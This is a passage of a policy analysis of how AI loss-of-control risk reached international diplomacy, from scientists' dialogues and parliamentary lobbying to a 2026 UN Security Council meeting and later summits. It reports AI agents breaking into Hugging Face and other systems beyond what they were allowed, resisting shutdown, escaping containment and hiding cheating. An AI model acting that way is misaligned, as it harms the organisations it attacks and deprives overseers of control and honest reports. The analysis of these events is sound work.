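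The Beijing text, the IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is the most specific about how AI systems should behave. It says that no system should copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance", or act to increase its own power unduly. It also rules out any system that could consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would cross the other lines. Those lines would be hard to enforce without this rule, because a deceptive system could pass tests it should fail. To enforce the lines, it proposes that governments register models and training runs above set thresholds, and open their markets only to countries whose rules pass an international audit.

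IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, calls for each state to have an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents, and for an international body to bring these authorities together. A developer whose model passed an early-warning threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists that the system is safe. The statement also calls for research into ways for states to check one another's claims, and asks governments to keep AI safety separate from their rivalry over AI capabilities.

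The London meeting, held a few months before the Hugging Face breach, gave loss of control less room than earlier meetings in the best-connected scientific dialogue on the subject. Its participants expected groups with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Citing urgency, they devoted nearly all of their statement to cyber and biological misuse, and mentioned loss of control in the closing paragraph as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". The change also fits the prediction by Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who criticised the Paris summit, that cooperation would begin with misuse. The participants were bolder about enforcement than before. They wanted governments and developers to write the thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release into a legal compact, as the full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) shows.

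### Did the Dialogues change anything?

The organisers report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, and *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* repeats the phrase, but the officials would probably have done so out of politeness whatever they thought. After the Shanghai meeting, Geoffrey Hinton told a vice-minister of science that AI must stay under human control. Shortly before the World AI Conference, he and Yao met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and one of the 24 members of China's Politburo. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control with both officials but notes that the official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed. Concordia AI is not neutral, because its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

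Some later events are consistent with the Dialogues having had influence. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and two months later his company was the only Chinese one among the first 16 to accept the Seoul commitments. The ministers in Seoul also worried about models that copy themselves without explicit human approval, which is close to the Beijing wording. But researchers had been discussing self-copying models for some time, so the ministers' staff could have found the idea elsewhere. China also did not sign the ministers' text.

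Better evidence comes from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. It covers the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025 as their country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include Yao, Fu Ying (a former vice-minister of foreign affairs) and Xue Lan (an adviser to China's State Council), all of whom have signed Dialogue statements. Singer and colleagues found that taking part in international forums and statements, including Bletchley and the 2023 extinction statement, had made AI safety a legitimate subject for policy in China. They attribute this change to years of work by a well-connected group, so the Dialogues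 account for only part of it.

Singer and colleagues also reported that in mid-2025 the association represented China abroad but did not test Chinese models, and that it had not led to any binding safety rules. They thought the government had backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Unofficial talks had helped to create a useful counterpart for foreign safety institutes, but Chinese developers did not have to change anything.

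President Xi Jinping's own words are harder to interpret. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion by China specialists hosted at Stanford University, identifies his speech at the World AI Conference in 2026 as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. The contributors doubt that he meant the same thing by it as AI safety researchers do. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal the day before the speech gave human control a broader meaning, which included preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI.

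Chinese officials had also used similar language before the Dialogues began. In July 2023, three months before the scientists met at Ditchley Park, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the stop button. His remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. To show that the Dialogues worked, one would need something more specific in a Chinese or American official text, such as registration of large training runs, and a participant or official who could say how it got there.

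Unofficial texts can also end up reflecting the host government's policy. Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who signed three of the Dialogue statements, and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation that the Chinese government backs. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system centred on the UN, China's preferred forum, and criticises export controls and "technological blockades". The contributors may well believe this, but an American official would have an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the report.

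### The April 2026 visit to Shanghai and Beijing

Three Americans tried a quicker version of the same method in the weeks before President Trump met Xi in Beijing. They landed in Shanghai on 22 April and left Beijing on 28 April. Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, is a former FBI agent and White House cybersecurity adviser. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, used to direct AI strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre. Karson Elmgren, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, researches China at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

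In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) write that they went to present an American case on loss of control, hear how their Chinese counterparts approached it, and find out whether there was a basis for structured dialogue. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained how people might supervise systems too complex to check by hand, using layers of monitoring and other AI systems. Kelly presented a method borrowed from intelligence agencies, which agree in advance on signs that a crisis is coming and then watch for them.

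The three spoke at the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University and at the China and Globalization Forum in Beijing. They also met researchers, officials and company representatives in private, and considered some of these conversations the most substantive of the trip. They concluded that there is a basis for dialogue.

The three visitors have given the only account of the private meetings, and they do not name the officials or describe any proposal that the Chinese side accepted. Their trip also cannot explain why AI was on the presidents' agenda. While they were still in China, the Wall Street Journal reported that it would be, and the South China Morning Post reported on 24 April that Senator Steve Daines would take a bipartisan congressional delegation to the same two cities. The visit could still have influenced what officials said about AI once they met. Evidence of that would be a joint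 list of warning signs like Kelly's, or a later official dialogue staffed by people he and his colleagues had briefed.

The travellers' institutions also have ties to campaigners. Kelly's institute, IST, says it has support from the Future of Life Institute for its AI Risk Barometer, a project begun in 2025 to study national security professionals' views of advanced AI and loss of control. These ties do not discredit the visit, but Chinese officials looking for signals from Washington had reason to be unsure whom the three spoke for.

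### Briefing members of parliament one by one

When a government is unwilling to take up an issue, advocates can approach legislators instead. Ministers and diplomats usually conduct foreign policy, but legislators can question them, hold hearings, amend laws and vote on treaties.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024 without knowing any of them. Its staff ask for a meeting, explain the risk, and invite the member to sign a short statement. They then encourage supportive members to speak in public and act in parliament. Signatories of the *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligent systems would "compromise national and global security" and that Britain should keep its promise to bring in binding rules for the most powerful AI. Reminding members of this promise makes it easier for them to sign,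 especially if their own party made it.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 sat in the two houses at Westminster, roughly one member in 15, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Nearly half of those who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. About three people did this work full time. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* adds that recruitment became easier after the first 40 to 50 supporters, who began to introduce their colleagues.

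The post by lgonza and a co-author compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest, at about 94 parliamentarians a year. The two writers disclose that they belong to a group founded by some ControlAI staff and that ControlAI commented on their draft. Their method also favours young campaigns, because most campaigns slow down once they have signed the easiest recruits, and the post compares ControlAI's first 16 months with the 40-year average of Results UK, a development charity. The Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth climate campaign, was faster than ControlAI, winning the support of 412 MPs in three and a half years, though it asked less of them. It also achieved its goal, the Climate Change Act of 2008.

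ControlAI's supporters have brought about several official actions. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI, which advised on the amendment, calls these "kill switch" powers. By early May the House of Commons had not considered it. Sobel also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

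The amendment deals directly with loss of control, since the UN Panel's definition includes being unable to stop a system. But it would apply only to computers in Britain, and most leading models run elsewhere. Its main diplomatic value might be as an example that Britain could ask other governments to copy.

Credit for debates is also hard to assign. PauseAI UK, another campaign group, says it proposed a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, sent a memo to all MPs and drafted some of the speeches. ControlAI lists MPs' remarks in debates that same month as a sign that its message was spreading. Both may be right, but they cannot each claim the full effect. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), a Fortune article, at least comes from outside both groups. It reports that politicians in London increasingly think AI should be recognized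 as such a threat, and names Luciana Berger, a former MP now in the Lords, as leading the effort through ControlAI.

Critics can object that a member who signs after one briefing has heard only the campaigners' side. ControlAI's defenders can fairly reply that ministers hear the industry's side far more often. According to lgonza's post, ministers had more than 530 meetings with the industry on AI policy over about the same period. Those meetings may also explain why 125 signatures have not yet changed the government's position.

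The campaign comes closest to foreign policy in Canada. One ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers there in nine months, and parliamentary committees then heard testimony from the group and its allies (Andrea 2026, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*). Canadian legislators from several parties have since signed a ControlAI statement asking their government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. The campaign would have worked as diplomacy if Canadian ministers proposed such a regime to other governments after previously refusing to. So far, the signatures and hearings show that legislators are willing to listen.

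### Reaching the host before a summit

The host decides what an AI summit discusses, so one conversation with the organisers could achieve more than many with legislators, but it has to happen early. The scientists at Ditchley Park issued their statement the day before the Bletchley summit opened, by which time negotiators had presumably finished the declaration. France chose the name "AI Action Summit" about nine months before the Paris summit.

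The Future Society, one of the organisers of the red-lines call, spent months preparing its 2025 Athens Roundtable. Its *2025 Athens Roundtable Report* describes public panels in the morning, which included staff from the British AI Security Institute and NATO, and two closed sessions in the afternoon. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which resulted from the roundtable, lists loss of control among seven areas that need red lines, but warns that not everyone agreed with the recommendations. It came out in February 2026, the same month as the New Delhi summit, probably too late to influence the summit's declaration.

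Advocates also organised a session on safety at the New Delhi summit. One speaker called for a slowdown until scientists broadly agree that development is safe, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. The officials on the panel chose milder steps when asked what they would do in the next year. Singapore's minister Josephine Teo wanted to update the Singapore Consensus and improve testing tools, and Malaysia's Gobind Singh Deo wanted to build lasting institutions, Digital Watch reported. Singapore did publish an updated Consensus that July, although Teo's government already ran the project and might have updated it anyway.

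The UN invites written recommendations from anyone, and it received more than 1,500 over six months before its Global Dialogue in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. One came from CFG, a European think tank, which argued in its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that few decisions about AI's direction get any democratic discussion between countries. Most groups that wrote in ranked safety first, but governments, which do the negotiating, were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first.

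Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025) reports that Juha Heikkilä, who advises the European Commission on international AI policy, complained at a UN agency's 2025 summit that hardly anyone checks whether such recommendations are carried out or how well they work. A fair test of advocates' influence on a summit would be to compare the host's programme before and after they met its staff, then ask the staff why it changed. Hosts seldom publish early drafts, so advocates who want credit for a line in a communiqué would need an official willing to confirm their influence.

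## How did loss of control come before the UN Security Council in September 2026?

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 and used it to give loss of control its most prominent hearing so far. On the 23rd, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly, it convened the Council's first meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, a description that Stanciuc (2026), *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, takes from Security Council Report. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had become public two months earlier. In the fortnight before the meeting, the heads of several leading AI companies had begun asking for slower development. Scientists, officials and campaigners had been preparing the ground since 2023. Any of these developments could explain the meeting's timing, and the dates help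 to tell them apart.

### The Council's earlier meetings on AI

Before 2026 the Council had held three formal meetings on AI. Its members had also organised informal ones, including Arria-formula meetings, which individual members host outside the official programme. No meeting in this table before the last one was mainly about loss of control.

| Date | Who convened it | Subject | Place of loss of control |
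|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Britain | AI and international peace (formal) | Raised in speeches, including China's |
| December 2023 | Albania and the United Arab Emirates | Hate speech and disinformation (informal) | Outside the subject |
| December 2024 | United States | Opportunities and risks of AI for peace (formal) | No separate topic |
| April 2025 | Greece, France and South Korea | Safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI (informal) | No separate topic |
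| September 2025 | South Korea | Risks and benefits of AI for peace, including military uses (formal) | Named by Bengio as one of three risks |
| 2 September 2026 | The Council, informally | Practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts | Outside the subject |
| 23 September 2026 | France | AI and international security (formal) | The main concern |

In July 2023, China's ambassador spoke of AI as a runaway horse, but the United States was more worried that governments would use it to censor or repress people, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired the council's next formal meeting on AI, which Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* describes as a general discussion of opportunities and risks.

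According to Security Council Report, South Korea's questions in its concept note for September 2025 covered the most immediate risks from the misuse of AI and ways to use AI in peace operations and early warning. None concerned a system that acts against its makers' wishes, but Bengio raised that possibility, telling the Council that scientists still did not know how to design AI that always follows its instructions. He named the loss of human control alongside malicious use and the concentration of power.

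The American delegate, by contrast, called "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Most other speakers talked about military AI or the gap between rich and poor countries. When Guterres and Portugal's president called for human control, they meant control over the use of force. Loss of control was therefore still at stage 1 in the Council, where a subject comes up in speeches.

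### From the July breach to High-Level Week

Before the breach became known, the UN Scientific Panel warned in its report of 1 July 2026 that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", a line Rudaw quoted. The Panel also found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which counted about 17,600 actions by them over five days. Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Events moved quickly in September:

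- 8 September: Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the company, put the chance above 10%. Within days Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.
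- 16 September: Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, with the climate crisis and inequality (Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) has his remarks).
- 18 September: Canada's minister Evan Solomon convened like-minded ministers to discuss cooperation on AI safety, a meeting that The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026) mentions in an account of British and Canadian policy.
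- 21 September: The UN Panel released its brief on the breach, and Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control.
- 22 September: In his farewell address to the Assembly, Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI. President Trump rejected any global scheme to control it.
- 23 September: The Security Council met.

### What the Panel concluded about the breach

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered two interpretations of the Hugging Face breach. Its "default interpretation" was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do. If so, the remedy is familiar and mostly requires discipline. The other interpretation, which the Panel called "more insidious", was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.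 In that case, better passwords and tighter networks may work for a while, but nobody knows whether today's safeguards will work against agents that can understand and plan around them.

The Panel did not choose between the two. It concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents, particularly as the agents become more capable and harder to monitor. It also said that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling". That word spread most widely, and the Future of Life Institute repeated it later in the week.

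The more careful part of the brief got less attention. In it, the Panel separated what the incident shows from what might happen later with more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not rule one out or treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

One suggestion in the brief was especially relevant to the Security Council, whose job is collective security. The Panel wrote that AI safety may now concern collective security, and not just the way companies govern themselves, because a local failure could spread across borders. It published the brief as an advance unedited version while leaders were arriving in New York, evidently so that they would have it that week.

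Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, pointed out that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. She doubted that these would be enough for more autonomous agents, and wanted checks on both the AI and the system around it.

### The Call for Control and its signatories

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their statement on the same day. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), runs to fewer than 300 words and makes three demands:

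1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

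The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Like the Bletchley Declaration, their text does not use the phrase "loss of control", but this time the signatories cited real events in which AI systems had bypassed test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

The demand for "mandatory" testing is weaker than it sounds, because the leaders addressed it to companies, which cannot place themselves under a legal duty, and did not promise to require testing by law in their own countries. The third demand would come closest to creating obligations that others can check, but it only asks states to explore the idea. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The leaders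 did not call for the slowdown that company heads had just requested, though Støre said separately that the most advanced models should be developed at a pace that lets people keep control.

Twenty-two people signed the call at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). A day later, the Dutch government's version had 21 countries and the Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports his figure but does not list the new signatories.

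Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia were the only three of the Security Council's 15 members on the first list of signatories. No permanent member signed at the launch. Hindustan Times noted that Britain and France were missing, as well as the United States and China. France was about to chair its own meeting and Britain was preparing to lead the G20, so both may have preferred to promote their own initiatives, though that is a guess.

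A journalist at the broadcaster NRK asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call like this changes. He conceded the point and said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic means available, because a few companies in a few countries do the leading research (Revheim-Rafaelsen and Aas, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

Some campaigners thought the leaders had chosen the wrong approach. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs AlgorithmWatch, argued that society is losing control of the companies, not the technology. He said that a global agreement would take years, but that the EU and the United States could act at once by enforcing European law and the laws against computer attacks. He told the news agency whose report cash.ch published as *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions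 would quickly end reckless conduct.

The Future of Life Institute, which worries much more than AlgorithmWatch about future systems, reached a similar view. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted every country to license AI developers, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. He also wanted to halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. A national government could adopt most of this without a treaty, but only a government with legal power over the leading developers, or a market they can't do without, could make it effective.

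### What speakers told the Council on 23 September

A European diplomat told Reuters before the meeting that its main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI "losing control" in ways that affect international security. The diplomat gave the example of algorithms whose interaction triggers a war, which is closer to the Council's traditional work than a breach at a software company. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting and compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and to the runaway computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

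Bengio, who spoke first, said that AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating, and that these "would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings of being a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had validated the evidence. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He asked governments for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, agreements that promote AI that is safe by design, and licences for frontier AI.

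Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He argued that companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. This puts more of the burden of proof on developers than the Seoul commitments did, under which each company would stop only after finding a problem under its own thresholds. Like Bengio, Altman wanted fast and accurate incident reporting. He also proposed common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

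Amodei described two dangers, misuse, such as for biological weapons, and loss of control if AI advances faster than its developers' ability to control it. He recommended starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments would then add ways to verify what frontier models can do and common standards for testing the models for misuse and loss of control.

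Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said of the breach, "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI." The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that his company had used a Chinese model for its defence because comparable American tools restricted what it could do. On that account, strict limits on models can also leave defenders worse off.

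Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, gave the executives the warmest reception. He said they were right to tell governments that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". He promised that Britain would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global structures. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council. He thought the Council should help countries share best practices and build their own capacity. His argument is reasonable, since governments that write global rules too early could lock in the wrong ones. But much of what Bengio, Altman and Amodei requested, such as common measurements and incident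 reports, would give governments the understanding that Kratsios says they lack. The disagreement is partly about whether states should gain that understanding separately or together. The American statement of 2025 had dismissed the risk as "so-called", whereas Kratsios argued about what follows from it, but the American position on global governance had not changed.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, thus accepting the subject of the meeting. But he accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", and warned against forming technological cliques and making other countries take sides. He also promoted open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

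Press accounts of the meeting record speeches but no agreed text, so the issue reached stage 3, a meeting of its own. The Council has limited means to take it further. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) argues that a new subsidiary body or agenda item would need a consensus among the permanent members that does not exist. The study deals mainly with AI in armed conflict, but two of the gaps it identifies matter just as much for loss of control. The Council has no regular access to technical experts on AI, and its members have not worked out when an AI risk would count as a "threat to the peace" under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the finding that lets the Council impose binding measures. Members are used to dealing with identifiable actors, but an AI agent acting against its developer's wishes has no hostile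 government behind it.

The study recommends regular briefings on AI and better use of the Council's existing expert bodies. It also finds some value in debate itself, because states can gradually turn a concept into customary law by repeating it. Its example is "meaningful human control", which states have mostly applied to weapons, so a similar norm for civilian AI would have to start almost from nothing.

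### Three explanations and the dates

The three explanations make different predictions, but they can be combined under Kingdon's theory, in which a shock matters only if a workable proposal already exists.

The evidence fits the view that the breach was a focusing event that caused the meeting. Officials cited it, and after July their attention moved from misuse to systems that act on their own. The Panel devoted its first brief to the breach, the leaders described such incidents in the Call, and France made loss of control its main concern one year after South Korea had asked about misuse. Incidents that go unnoticed don't have this effect. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June, and that case seems to have had no diplomatic consequences over the summer.

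On 2 September, more than a month after OpenAI disclosed the breach, the Council's informal dialogue was still about practical uses of AI. This is only weak evidence against the breach as the explanation, because members may have planned the session earlier and August is a quiet month for diplomats.

Years of preparation had left people, institutions and proposals ready for use. The General Assembly had created the Panel a year before the breach, so scientists with an official mandate could publish an assessment within about two months of the breach. Bengio had already briefed the Council. Ministers had discussed capability thresholds in Seoul, and scientists had called for incident reporting in Venice, well before the leaders put both into the Call.

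But preparation alone does not explain the date. France also held the presidency in April 2025, with the same power over the programme. That month it joined Greece and South Korea in organising an informal meeting on "harnessing safe, inclusive, and trustworthy AI", according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The French government already cared about AI, but it did not call a formal meeting on loss of control until after the breach.

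If the company heads' change of tone was decisive, we would expect leaders to have cited their warnings and acted after them. Several did cite them. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that the Call responded to concerns from AI company representatives, the text mentions warnings from "leading scientists and executives", and Miliband centred his speech on them. The executives also drew much of the publicity for the Council meeting. Altman's participation became public only in the week before the meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026).

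The timing fits this explanation less well. Council presidents agree the month's programme with other members at the start of the month, so France had probably chosen the subject before the executives called for a slowdown after 8 September. Norway and Finland would have had less than two weeks to write the Call and collect 22 signatures. Governments can do that with a text that short, but Støre may also have meant concerns that companies had raised earlier. Altman and Amodei had signed the extinction statement in 2023, but the Council held no such meeting then. Their willingness to ask for a slowdown was new, and it came after their companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems.

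The breach therefore best explains why the Council took up loss of control specifically, and earlier work best explains why governments and scientists could respond so fast. The executives probably widened support for the Call and made the meeting harder to ignore. Luck also helped, because the presidency rotates alphabetically and a willing government happened to hold it in the week when most leaders were in New York.

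This order of importance is tentative. It could be tested by finding out when France first proposed the subject to other Council members and when Norway and Finland first circulated a draft. A proposal from before July would suggest that preparation mattered most, one from August that the breach did, and one from mid-September that the executives did.

### How many leaders raised AI

Gill said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI during the Assembly's High-Level Week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. If each of the 135 spoke for a different country, they represented about 70% of the UN's 193 members. The increase is probably too large to come from counting errors alone, and it suggests that AI has become a normal subject for leaders' speeches.

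The figure is much weaker evidence of concern about loss of control. Leaders worry about AI for many reasons, including jobs, disinformation and access to computing power. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told the 2026 Assembly that AI might begin to decide what happens on the battlefield. A count of "concerns over AI" would probably include his speech, although it dealt with military AI. It could also include a leader who fears that safety rules will keep poor countries from getting the technology.

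Gill did not explain how the UN had counted, so it is unclear whether it searched for a word or judged each speech, or whether it looked at the same set of events in both years. Starting in 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared, also makes the increase look larger. Without a figure for 2025, nobody can tell how much of the rise came after the breach. Researchers could get a better measure by counting the published speeches in each year since 2022 that mention AI systems acting beyond human control. That count would still not show what leaders are willing to agree to.

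### The Bridgetown summit and Britain's plan for the G20

Gill presented the Special Summit on AI Safety, held in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, as a way to build on this momentum. Guterres hosted it with Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley. The UN's advance estimates of attendance ranged from 150 to more than 250 people, some of them online. Those expected included ministers from Norway and Finland, industry leaders and members of the UN Panel. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts. The programme excluded military AI, and the organisers did not plan to negotiate a text.

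A small island state was a fitting host because its government has to live with systems that it did not build and cannot test. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have only six. According to the Berliner Zeitung, Mottley said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados and that her government needs an emergency switch, and she wanted the power to stop a system written into the terms of purchase. Such a condition would give a small state some of the control that the UN Panel's definition is about over the systems it buys, but it would not help against an agent that breaks in from abroad.

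The hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in building AI capacity in the Global South. Mottley said that participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, and had proposed regional pools of computer chips that several countries could share (Xinhua). The programme therefore covered both loss of control and access to AI, as access-first governments had wanted, but the Call to Action is more specific about capacity than about control.

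Guterres asked states to develop a framework within a year that would include independent testing of advanced models, common standards, and cross-border reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Under his proposal, countries could keep different national systems as long as these were compatible. Gill had said of the plan beforehand that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety institutions.

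None of this is binding. The Call to Action provides no firm funding and names no donors for the fund Guterres has proposed, which would start with about $3 billion. The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office in December 2026, so someone else will have to press governments to meet his one-year deadline.

Britain has gone furthest in following up what it told the Council. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement, and that countries must agree that people always keep control. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency, with four guardrails:

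- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The British AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Norway and Finland could collect signatures from whoever agreed with them, but the G20 issues declarations by consensus, so Burnham will need both Washington and Beijing to accept his wording.

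## Which governments need to be in the room?

Advocates disagree about whether to wait for American and Chinese consent, which Andy Burnham needs for his Manchester Compact. Some would leave the subject to the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the leading models. Others want middle powers (states with diplomatic or economic weight that do not host the leading developers) to start without them. Many UN officials and diplomats would include every state, because loss of control could harm any of them. The choice affects more than attendance, because each group of governments has different powers over the companies.

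### The case for Washington and Beijing alone

The argument for a two-country deal starts with the United States' and China's large share of AI computing power and models. By the UN Panel's figures, which Brookings cites, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. In 2024 the two countries released 73 cutting-edge models and the rest of the world 13, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. The two governments could halt most dangerous training runs by giving orders to perhaps a dozen companies, which no UN body has the power to do.

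The United States and China are each reluctant to slow AI development mainly because of the other. American officials worry that if they restrain American developers, Chinese ones will catch up, and Chinese officials worry that slowing down would make the American lead permanent. Only an agreement between the two countries can address both worries, and adding 30 more governments to the negotiation would not help with either.

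The risk of a dangerous misunderstanding is also greatest between the United States and China. Quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how either government would assure the other that an AI agent's intrusion into that country's infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, officials in Beijing would have had good reason to suspect an American operation.

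The Cold War offers a precedent for two governments making other countries safer without needing their votes. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

### What the two governments have agreed since 2024

President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, these were the two countries' first formal talks on AI and apparently did not cover nuclear weapons. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American export restrictions. The two sides issued no joint text, and no second round is publicly known to have happened before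 Biden left office.

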